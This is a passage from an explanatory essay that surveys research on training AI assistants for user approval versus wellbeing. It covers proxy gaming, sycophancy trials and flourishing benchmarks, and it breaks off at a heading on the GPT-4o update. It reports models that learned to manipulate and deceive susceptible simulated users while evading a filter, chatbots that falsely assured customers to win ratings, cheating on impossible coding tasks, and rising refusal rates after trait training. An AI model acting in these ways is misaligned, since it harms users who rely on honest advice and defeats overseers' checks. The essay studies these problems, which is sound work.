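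Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that generalizes this point. Suppose that no change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Then either the two rank all policies in the same order, or at least one of them is constant and so gives every policy the same score. Over the full range of possible policies, any useful proxy that doesn't rank them exactly as the true reward does can therefore be gamed in principle. They also cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a proxy that leaves out some of what matters can be arbitrarily bad. A welfare measure that covers mood and health but omits friendship would be such a proxy, and an assistant trained hard on it might have no incentive to preserve the woman's friendships.

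These results describe what can happen but don't show that it will. In the example, the correction is worth having up to at least a hundred drafts. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in ordinary reward-model training, works much like a limit on the number of drafts. But a developer can't work out the safe limit from the correlation, because the limit depends on how bad the rare errors are and how easily training finds them. The developer would have to repeat the check on replies from the newly trained assistant, since replies that exploit a flaw may be too rare to appear in any sample from the old one.

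## Experiments that train or score models against a welfare measure

Researchers have started to train and score language models against measures other than immediate approval. Most of this work uses other language models in place of human users and judges, so the results show more about how models respond to a measure than about whether the measure tracks anyone's wellbeing.

### What models learn from simulated users

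A developer can train an assistant on thumbs-up ratings from users instead of ratings from paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

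Williams and colleagues then tried adding safety training, and using another language model to filter out problematic replies during training. These remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. A filter removes only the manipulation it detects, so training can favour manipulation that it misses. The models date from 2024, so the experiments are poor evidence of how current assistants behave, but they show that training for approval can defeat a safeguard added to it.

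### Feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed the feedback itself. They argue that someone who rates a conversation as it ends has to predict how the advice will work out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Let $s$ stand for the facts the user is unsure about and $z$ for her state of mind after the conversation, which affects what she does next. If $U(s,z)$ is the benefit she can expect from then on, the value of the conversation in foresight and in hindsight is

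$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

Here $b$ is her own belief about the facts, while $P_W$ comes from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes without access to the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making her too hopeful, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading her to do something that the world model predicts will turn out well.

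Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and a platform for online courses. Each customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options or none. Only the chatbot can see the options' features, and even it can't see all of them. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcomes and judged the service. For each setting, it produced 11,000 comparisons between two chatbots' services, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The judge chose between the services either straight after the conversations (immediate feedback) or after being told whether the product it had bought met the requirement (partial hindsight).

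The researchers measured success by "true utility". A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs \$400 and a customer pays \$500 for another suitable one, he scores 400/500 = 0.8. If the chatbot instead falsely assures him that a \$300 set has the 8K resolution he needs, and he becomes 90% sure of it, buying that set is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 in foresight. That equals the score for the honest sale, but in hindsight the purchase is worth −1 because the set doesn't have 8K resolution.

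| Marketplace results | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but most bought an unsuitable product. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them made one. Training directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, gave a higher utility of −0.51. Hindsight also helped when the small chatbot model predicted the outcomes itself, although utility then rose only to 0.12.

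In the human study, 200 people each shopped for one item with an assigned requirement, half with each chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate. Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer with only those ratings could not have told which one was misleading customers. The study took about five minutes and nobody received a television, so people had less reason to check the chatbot's claims than if they had been spending their own money.

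The effects also extended beyond shopping. On tests for false statements in other kinds of tasks, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Information about outcomes therefore corrected the training signal. But true utility is the designers' formula for how cheaply a purchase meets a stated need, not a theory of wellbeing. A man who can't afford a television scores a perfect 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one, even if it puts him in debt. The formula also sets the penalty for an unsuitable purchase equal to the reward for the best one. Under that rule, a customer should never buy with less than an even chance of getting what he needs, but someone whose only fridge has just broken might reasonably accept worse odds.

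Partial hindsight also doesn't show the judge what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a \$950 model and didn't mention that a \$770 one had them too. The customer bought the recommended model, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. With partial hindsight, a judge would learn only that its racks adjust and would have no reason to mark the chatbot down. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the judge all the outcome information and should expose an omission like this one.

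Hindsight would be harder to use for the woman who quarrelled with her sister, because the effects of the advice could last for decades. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error from judging after $N$ steps shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^{N+1}$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on outcomes one step later. If a step is a month and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the months after the first year still carry $0.99^{13}$, or 88%, of the total weight. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

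### Rewarding traits

Developers can avoid predicting outcomes by rewarding how an assistant behaves. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose fifteen traits that address recurring concerns in alignment research, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and protecting the agency of people with less power. Another is "option-preserving patience", which means taking account of delayed effects and keeping future options open.

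A language model wrote test conversations for these traits in twelve domains, including health, law and education, each with criteria for a good reply. In a reinforcement-learning run, these conversations made up 5% of the training data, and replies that showed the traits earned higher rewards. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

On new conversations designed to test seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The team had trained the model for those traits, so the results on 53 independently built evaluations are more informative. The trained model did better on 44 of these, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. The average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations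 that used data from real use of OpenAI's products.

In a stricter test of transfer, the team limited the 5% to health conversations. The resulting model was still less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It was also less deceptive in its written reasoning. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations in the 5%, improved on evaluations of health advice.

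The most relevant result for correcting approval comes from a control model, which the team trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following, closer to what raters usually assess. The control model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So the gains came from changing the rewards and not from the conversations alone.

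The training also made the model more resistant to harmful instructions. When researchers told each model to play a persona that gives bad medical advice, the trained model's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A persona that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally.

But the trained model also refused more requests. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain all the gains, because the trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 evaluations on the questions that both models answered. The largest increase in refusals, from 7% to 40%, was on an evaluation of unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant, where the trained model earned a perfect score. That evaluation doesn't measure whether a lonely user calls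 a friend or sits alone after a refusal, which partly determines whether the refusal is good for her.

The study did not measure users' welfare. The traits are closer to the norms Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for an assistant's role than to a theory of what is good for people. Jagadeesh and colleagues say the list of traits is incomplete and that society should help decide which values advanced systems embody. They do not explain how a grader turned the criteria into rewards, and many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't fully repeat the tests. Still, the study is good evidence that a written standard can change a model's behaviour well beyond the cases developers train on.

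### From a theory of flourishing to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, from the technology company Gloo and its partners, is based on Tyler VanderWeele's account of flourishing. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* how they turned that account into a score from 0 to 100.

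Hilliard and colleagues first had to decide what counts as flourishing. They took the five areas of VanderWeele's questionnaire and added financial stability, which he includes in a longer version, and faith. VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. They cite surveys in which people with an active church life tend to flourish more, but those results would support VanderWeele's view just as well, since a cause of flourishing need not be part of it.

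The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have a correct answer, and many come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. Hilliard and colleagues say the mix mainly reflects what was available. The rest are open questions like "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models wrote many of these, basing some on research papers about flourishing.

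Other language models then mark the open answers. Each judge plays an expert in one area, such as a financial professional, and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it is actionable. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total, and promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100 points. The total is scaled proportionally so that the maximum, 32.5, becomes 100, and negative totals become 0. A reply that merely defers or declines to answer gets the same minimum score as a harmful one. OpenAI's team regards some extra refusals as appropriate, so a model could improve on OpenAI's evaluations while losing marks on this benchmark.

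Each area has three component scores: one for questions with correct answers, one for open questions in that area, and one for replies to other questions that a judge considers relevant to it. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which punishes a low component more than an ordinary average does. For OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, the faith score was

$$\sqrt[3]{74 \times 43 \times 25} \approx 43.$$

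The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores in the seven areas. The model o3 scored 72, but would have scored 78 without the faith area. The decision to count faith as part of flourishing is disputed, and it lowered o3's score by six points, as large as the gap between o3 and the models that scored 66.

The latest results come from Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), which covers 36 models tested by June. The highest scores were 83 to 84, below the threshold of 90 that Hilliard and colleagues chose as a sign of strong alignment and called somewhat arbitrary. Gloo also has a Christian version, which covers the same seven areas, but its judges look for biblical grounding and consistency with Christian belief. No model scored above 78 on it, and the average score for faith was 50, compared with 80 on the general version. The two versions can also rank models differently. GPT OSS 120B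 beats GPT-5 Mini by 84 to 82 on the general version but loses by 70 to 78 on the Christian one.

The rise from 72 to 84 is not a reliable measure of a year's progress in supporting flourishing, because the scoring has probably changed as well as the models. The average faith score on the general version rose from 35 in the 2025 paper to 80 in June 2026, which seems too large a jump for the models alone to explain. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with correct answers also fell from 83% to 37%, although Gloo says it kept the same evaluation settings. Those questions come from a general knowledge test, and Gloo plans to improve them.

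Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that testing whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following those people over time. Until someone does that, the benchmark shows only how well replies match a particular description of helpful advice. It might still help flag replies for human review, particularly if a model's score in one area suddenly drops.

### Judges that learned from similar ratings

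VanderWeele's theory doesn't come from chatbot ratings, so the benchmark's list of areas is largely independent of a reward model. The scores are less independent, because Gloo uses GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges, and developers train models like these partly on human ratings. If a judge has been shaped by people's preference for warm agreement, it may score validating the woman as good for her relationships for much the same reasons that 70 of the raters preferred it.

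Researchers often defend model judges by pointing to their agreement with people. Hilliard and colleagues cite a study in which a model agreed with human judgements more often than people agreed with one another. Liang and colleagues found that their simulated judge matched the majority of people in all ten shopping scenarios they tested. Such agreement is reassuring if the model is meant to replace human raters, but if it is meant to check their ratings, close agreement may mean that it repeats their mistakes. Ten scenarios is also a small sample, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match it in all ten about once in twenty tries.

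A more obvious worry is that judges favour models from their own family. Both of Gloo's judges are OpenAI models, and so are its four top scorers. Hilliard and colleagues note that research on such favouritism is mixed. GPT-4o-mini, already a judge in 2025, finished near the bottom with a score of 53, so it showed no sign of strongly favouring itself. Adding judges from other companies would help with family bias but not with errors that all the judges learned from similar human ratings.

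Those errors could begin with the conditions in which raters work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the proposal is that long periods of stressful work might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Suppose that 60% of the votes on the quarrel came from strained raters, who preferred validation 80% of the time, and the rest from rested raters, who preferred it 55% of the time. The overall share is then

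$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.70.$$

A reward model would learn the familiar gap of 0.85, whereas rested raters alone would have produced a gap of about 0.20. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the shift, and a model judge trained on similar votes could learn the same shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have not yet collected data.

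The training experiments give some reason to think that model judges can do better than the ratings behind them. Liang and colleagues' judge rewarded false claims when given only the conversation, but mostly stopped when it was also given a record of what the customer had bought. The judge was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the added facts. In OpenAI's control experiment, changing what the rewards favoured was enough to produce gains that rewarding general helpfulness didn't, and some of those gains appeared on evaluations that score replies against criteria written by doctors. A model judge can therefore apply information or expertise that raters lacked, even if it learned from people like them.

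This works best when the added information is easy to verify. Product details state whether a television has 8K resolution, but no record shows how the sister will respond to a message next spring. If developers used a world model to predict her response, the prediction might reflect the same assumptions about families as the raters' votes. Keeping the conversation out of the world model's input prevents the assistant's words from making the forecast too optimistic, but the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the world model consistently overrates.

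A developer could test a judge on past cases with known outcomes. The developer would have the judge score the original replies without seeing those outcomes, then count how many of the raters' mistakes it repeats. A judge that avoids many of those mistakes is worth using as a second source, even if it is no more accurate than the raters overall.

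## Trials with people: does approval track wellbeing?

Testing a judge on past cases requires records of how people fared after an assistant advised them. Several teams have begun to collect such records by having people talk to chatbots about their own lives. Some measured wellbeing afterwards, while others measured approval along with an outcome that approval might not reflect, such as whether a person still intends to apologize.

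### One conversation and the weeks after it

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships, and most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own in that area with GPT-4o. The researchers created eight conditions by varying how much the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether it gave concrete steps or general advice, and whether it could see the participant's personal details. A ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about hobbies and interests.

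Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the eight advice conditions said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot often gave tips about hobbies. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other instructions made no clear difference. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

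The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and satisfaction into a single wellbeing score. The table gives differences in how much that score changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice v hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice using personal details v hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
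| Followed advice v did not, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed advice v did not, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so these differences are all small. Talking about hobbies had cheered the control group up for a while, so the −0.09 does not mean that advice made people miserable. By the follow-up, both groups were roughly back where they had started, and the interval includes only very slight lasting benefits or harms from personal advice.

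In the lower half of the table, people who followed the personal advice improved more than people who didn't, and they rated it about one point higher out of five for making them feel better. People who followed tips about hobbies showed the same pattern, so a developer who saw only the figures for personal advice could easily be misled into thinking it had worked. Perhaps people with the energy to act on advice were going to feel better anyway, or perhaps people who like to give encouraging answers gave them to every question. The researchers also relied on participants to report whether they had followed the advice or tips.

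The trial is good evidence that one conversation with a chatbot about a personal problem does no more for wellbeing than one about gardening or football, at least among ordinary people with mostly modest problems. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether doing so is better than not. It also can't show the effects of months of daily use, or the effects on people in crisis, whom the researchers chose not to study. The researchers also screened the chatbot's replies, which kept 22 participants from seeing something potentially harmful. The model dates from May 2024, and OpenAI has since released several successors, whose advice might be better, or more persuasive when it is bad.

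Three weeks is also a short time to judge advice. Someone who follows advice to have a mole checked may feel no happier that month but benefit greatly from it ten years later.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a chatbot flatters people, which the institute's trial did not. It used conflicts much like the quarrel between the sisters. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts do not warrant it.

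In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the discussion site Reddit, where other users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with those users. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants in both experiments then answered questions on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7. The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by combining ratings of three statements, about apologizing, making things better and changing something in oneself.

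| Effect of taking the person's side | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

A developer who trained on the last three rows would therefore get an assistant that leaves people less willing to make up. Participants called the sycophantic version "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other version, so many of them apparently took its agreement for an impartial opinion. Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic version mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why people were less inclined to apologize.

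However, the experiments have no neutral comparison. A chatbot that tells people they were unjustified may make them more willing to apologize, but it may also annoy them, so the table can't separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately kept the conflicts ambiguous and nobody outside the conversation had judged them, so some participants were presumably in the right.

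Repairing a relationship is also not the same as improving one's wellbeing. If the woman's sister has been cruel to her for years, a lower score on the second row might be good for her. The researchers also measured people's intentions only minutes after the chat, so nobody knows how many acted on them.

### Three weeks of flattery

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included some of the same researchers, helped to fill these gaps. The team compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other party more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This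 suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the scolding, though the two teams did not measure quite the same things.

In their main three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to the sycophantic version of the chatbot, the neutral version, a version that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the person was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there.

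The sycophantic version did best on every measure of approval. People felt more understood by it, found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it, and intended more strongly to act on its suggestions. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral version were, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation ($d = 0.20$). If the scores follow a bell curve, an average user of the sycophantic version was less satisfied than about 58% of people who used the neutral one.

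They spent as much time with others as before and felt about as well understood by them, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. People who used the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis attributes 41% of the loss in satisfaction to this narrower gap, although such analyses are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers could not assign the gap at random.

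Higher approval did not come with better general mood, which did not differ among the three versions. The trial therefore found a modest harm to social satisfaction, and the only measured benefit was that people enjoyed the conversations more. The harm needs confirming, because social satisfaction was one of many outcomes and the researchers had listed it beforehand as exploratory. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the harm would grow or fade.

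In another study, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Usefulness therefore doesn't explain their choice, though they didn't necessarily think the advice was poor, since users in the three-week study rated the sycophantic version as more helpful.

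Developers build reward models from choices like these. The sycophantic style won 273 of the 500 votes, and the published test statistic implies that the other two got 125 and 102. If a developer fitted scores to these votes, using the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to three options, the sycophantic style would score $\ln(273/125)$, or about 0.78, above the runner-up. That is close to the gap of 0.85 in the quarrel, and training an assistant hard on these scores could magnify it in the same way, even though 227 people chose one of the other styles.

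### Whether people want more flattery than they already get

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no evidence that people always prefer more agreement, a preference that would make assistants trained on approval ever more sycophantic. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much of \$3 to send to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

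The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and this rose to 77% with the extra instruction. People rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful, by 0.07 points out of five, and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.03. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from an average of 65%, though that last difference could well be chance. These choices had some consequence because the researchers honoured one of them for a random 1% of participants.

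The effect on decisions was more surprising. To measure it, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who began by leaning towards a high answer (a large gift, say) with people who leaned towards a low one. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's decisions by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the second group's by 0.103. The distance between the groups therefore changed by

$$-0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216.$$

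A sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their own leanings. The team surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted the opposite. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Even a flattering adviser seems to mention things its listener hadn't thought of. The more sycophantic version left the distance between the groups almost unchanged, at −0.033, so flattery cancelled most of this benefit. In this experiment, people approved slightly more of the version that made them reconsider.

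Dividing \$3 with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to speak to one's sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may do more harm where people's pride is involved. They also measured decisions rather than wellbeing. But their finding is compatible with the idea that training on approval made assistants sycophantic. If approval rises with agreement up to some point and then falls, a company that trained its assistant on approval would end up near the peak, where a little more agreement makes hardly any difference to approval. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that every one favoured the user's leaning, with no clear increase since 2024. This is some reassurance that flattery isn't steadily getting worse, but it doesn't show whether the amount of agreement people like best is also good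 for them.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain (2026), shows much the same curve by measuring both accuracy and approval. They instructed one model, GPT-5.4-mini, to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, and left a fourth version unchanged. They measured how often each version answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it out of five.

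| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Extremely sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

People were clearly less satisfied with the objective version and found it less respectful. But they did not like the extremely sycophantic version any better than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference either way.

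The two columns come from different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody in the study preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The instruction to be objective may also have made the model colder, and people may have disliked its manner rather than its independence. If so, a developer could win back much of the approval by making an accurate assistant kinder, without making it agree more. In a second task, 198 other people revised their own emails with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. An AI grader rated the finished emails about equally good, so neither bluntness nor flattery had a detectable effect on their quality.

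Asking raters about long-term benefit does not fully avoid the problem, because they can only predict it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) had teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compare replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The raters didn't know which replies came from AI models and which were among the most popular on Reddit. They preferred the AI replies, and by a wider margin when asked about long-term benefit. The wording of the question therefore matters somewhat, but the raters were judging what would help strangers, and the study did not follow those people up.

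### An app built to improve wellbeing

The chatbots in these trials were general-purpose assistants. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested one designed to support wellbeing. The chatbot, part of a phone app called Flourish, asks users how they are feeling, talks it over briefly and suggests an activity drawn from research on wellbeing, such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. It also encourages users to spend time with other people, not just the app.

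The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to go on a waiting list. By the sixth week, the app group reported more positive emotion than the waiting-list group ($d = 0.33$), so an average app user scored higher than about 63% of the waiting list. Loneliness fell faster in the app group, and belonging and resilience rose. A broad measure of flourishing held steady in the app group but fell slightly in the waiting-list group. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

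Approval and wellbeing moved together in this study. When asked what using the app had been like, 58% of students mentioned, unprompted, that their overall wellbeing had improved. But all the students knew they had the app and what it was for, and students who expect an app to help may answer positively about both the app and their wellbeing. The institute's trial suggests how much this could matter. If Luettgau and colleagues had compared people who took advice with only those who got nothing, they might have mistaken a general lift from chatting for a benefit of the advice. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they need a comparison group that also chats, such as students who use a chatbot to talk about films.

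There are other reasons for caution. Most of the differences over time only just reached statistical significance, and few would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it, although those who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties. Still, nearly all the results are in the same direction, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. The results give some reason to think that a developer who aims to improve users' wellbeing can do so slightly without losing their approval.

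### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

Economists faced the same question long before chatbots, because they usually infer what is good for people from what people choose. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two imaginary options they would choose and which would give them higher wellbeing. One pair compared a job that pays \$80,000 and allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a job that pays \$140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves less time to sleep.

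People usually chose the option they predicted would be better for their own wellbeing. The exceptions followed a pattern. Among people who made the same prediction about their wellbeing, Benjamin and colleagues could partly explain their choices by what else they expected from the options, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status.

Bad forecasts of happiness can't explain these mismatches, because the same person made both the forecast and the choice. For example, someone might choose the \$140,000 job while predicting that she would be less happy in it. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people may describe themselves as more ambitious or devoted than they would turn out to be.

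For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked American Facebook users how much money they would need to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and paid a randomly chosen group to do it. Economists often treat such a price as a measure of how much a free product benefits its users. Yet the people who left reported higher wellbeing than those who stayed. Those who left also used Facebook less afterwards and asked for less money to leave again.

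The price people asked to leave Facebook fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*. On average, someone who had asked for \$100 would have asked for about \$86 after a month off Facebook that had, if anything, made her feel better. The experiment also left out the people who valued Facebook most, because the researchers randomized only those who would leave for \$102 or less, according to City A.M.'s *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*.

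### Which measure is at fault

A gap like this may mean that the questionnaire is right and people choose badly, or that scientists have misread what people want. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a UCLA Anderson Review article about research by Benjamin and others, raises the second possibility.

A simple formula shows why the gap alone can't settle this. Suppose a woman picks the better-paid job if

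$$\Delta h + \Delta m + e > 0,$$

where $\Delta h$ is how much higher she would score on a wellbeing questionnaire with that job than with the other one, $\Delta m$ is its advantage in everything else she cares about, and $e$ is the effect of any mistake. If she expects to score one point lower and takes the job anyway, then $\Delta m + e$ must be more than 1. She might care a good deal about purpose and status and be making no mistake at all. Or she might care about neither, and be choosing out of habit or because the salary caught her eye. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same difficulty in general.

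Another possibility is that $\Delta m$ includes things that are not part of her own good. If she wants the money for her children, the choice may be worse for her, as the questionnaire indicates, but still not be a mistake. She is in the same position as the doctor who goes to the remote clinic for her patients' sake.

Researchers can learn more about the two terms by collecting other evidence, as Benjamin and colleagues did when they asked about purpose and family. Their findings suggest that $\Delta m$ is often large. The standard wellbeing questions are very short. One example, quoted at the start of an early version of their paper, asks how satisfied people are with their lives "as a whole these days". One answer probably doesn't capture everything that people weigh when they choose a job.

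Allcott and colleagues gathered evidence about whether users misjudged Facebook by having them leave it for a month. The 14% drop suggests that users had overrated Facebook, judged by their own later view. The remaining 86% isn't necessarily its true value, because a habit may survive a month's break. The break may also have changed what people wanted without teaching them anything, in which case even the 14% isn't clearly an error. The people who left also knew less about the news, which a happiness questionnaire would not measure. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would have to weigh that loss against the better mood.

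The wellbeing scores in the chatbot trials could also be misleading. In the institute's trial, a man who took advice to change careers might be retraining three weeks later, tired and no happier but glad to be doing it, and his score would be counted as evidence against the advice. Scores may also be too high, for example if students rated their wellbeing more favourably because they hoped an app would help them.

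People's reasons for approving of a sycophantic chatbot can help show whether their approval tracks their wellbeing. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described a chatbot that always took their side as fair or free from bias. If they wanted to use it again because they believed that, their preference rests on a false belief, and a theory of informed preference would discount it. The people who picked the sycophantic version in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study more often said that it understood them and was easy to talk to. Those are real benefits, at least to a hedonist, and a person can want them without holding any false belief. Choosing a sycophantic chatbot may therefore be a mistake for one person and reasonable for another.

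A developer could try to tell the two apart by warning the woman, before she chooses a style of assistant, that one of them will nearly always take her side, and that people who used something similar for three weeks became slightly less satisfied with their friends and families. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings like this change what people choose. If she switches, her first choice probably depended on not knowing this. If she understands the warning and still wants the assistant that takes her side, the case for calling her choice a mistake is much weaker, and the developer would need some other reason to override it.

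## What happened in deployed products

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users who had tried it before the release liked it, but some of the company's own testers thought something was wrong with it. The episode shows how one company weighed user ratings against other evidence for a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

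### How the GPT-4o update shipped

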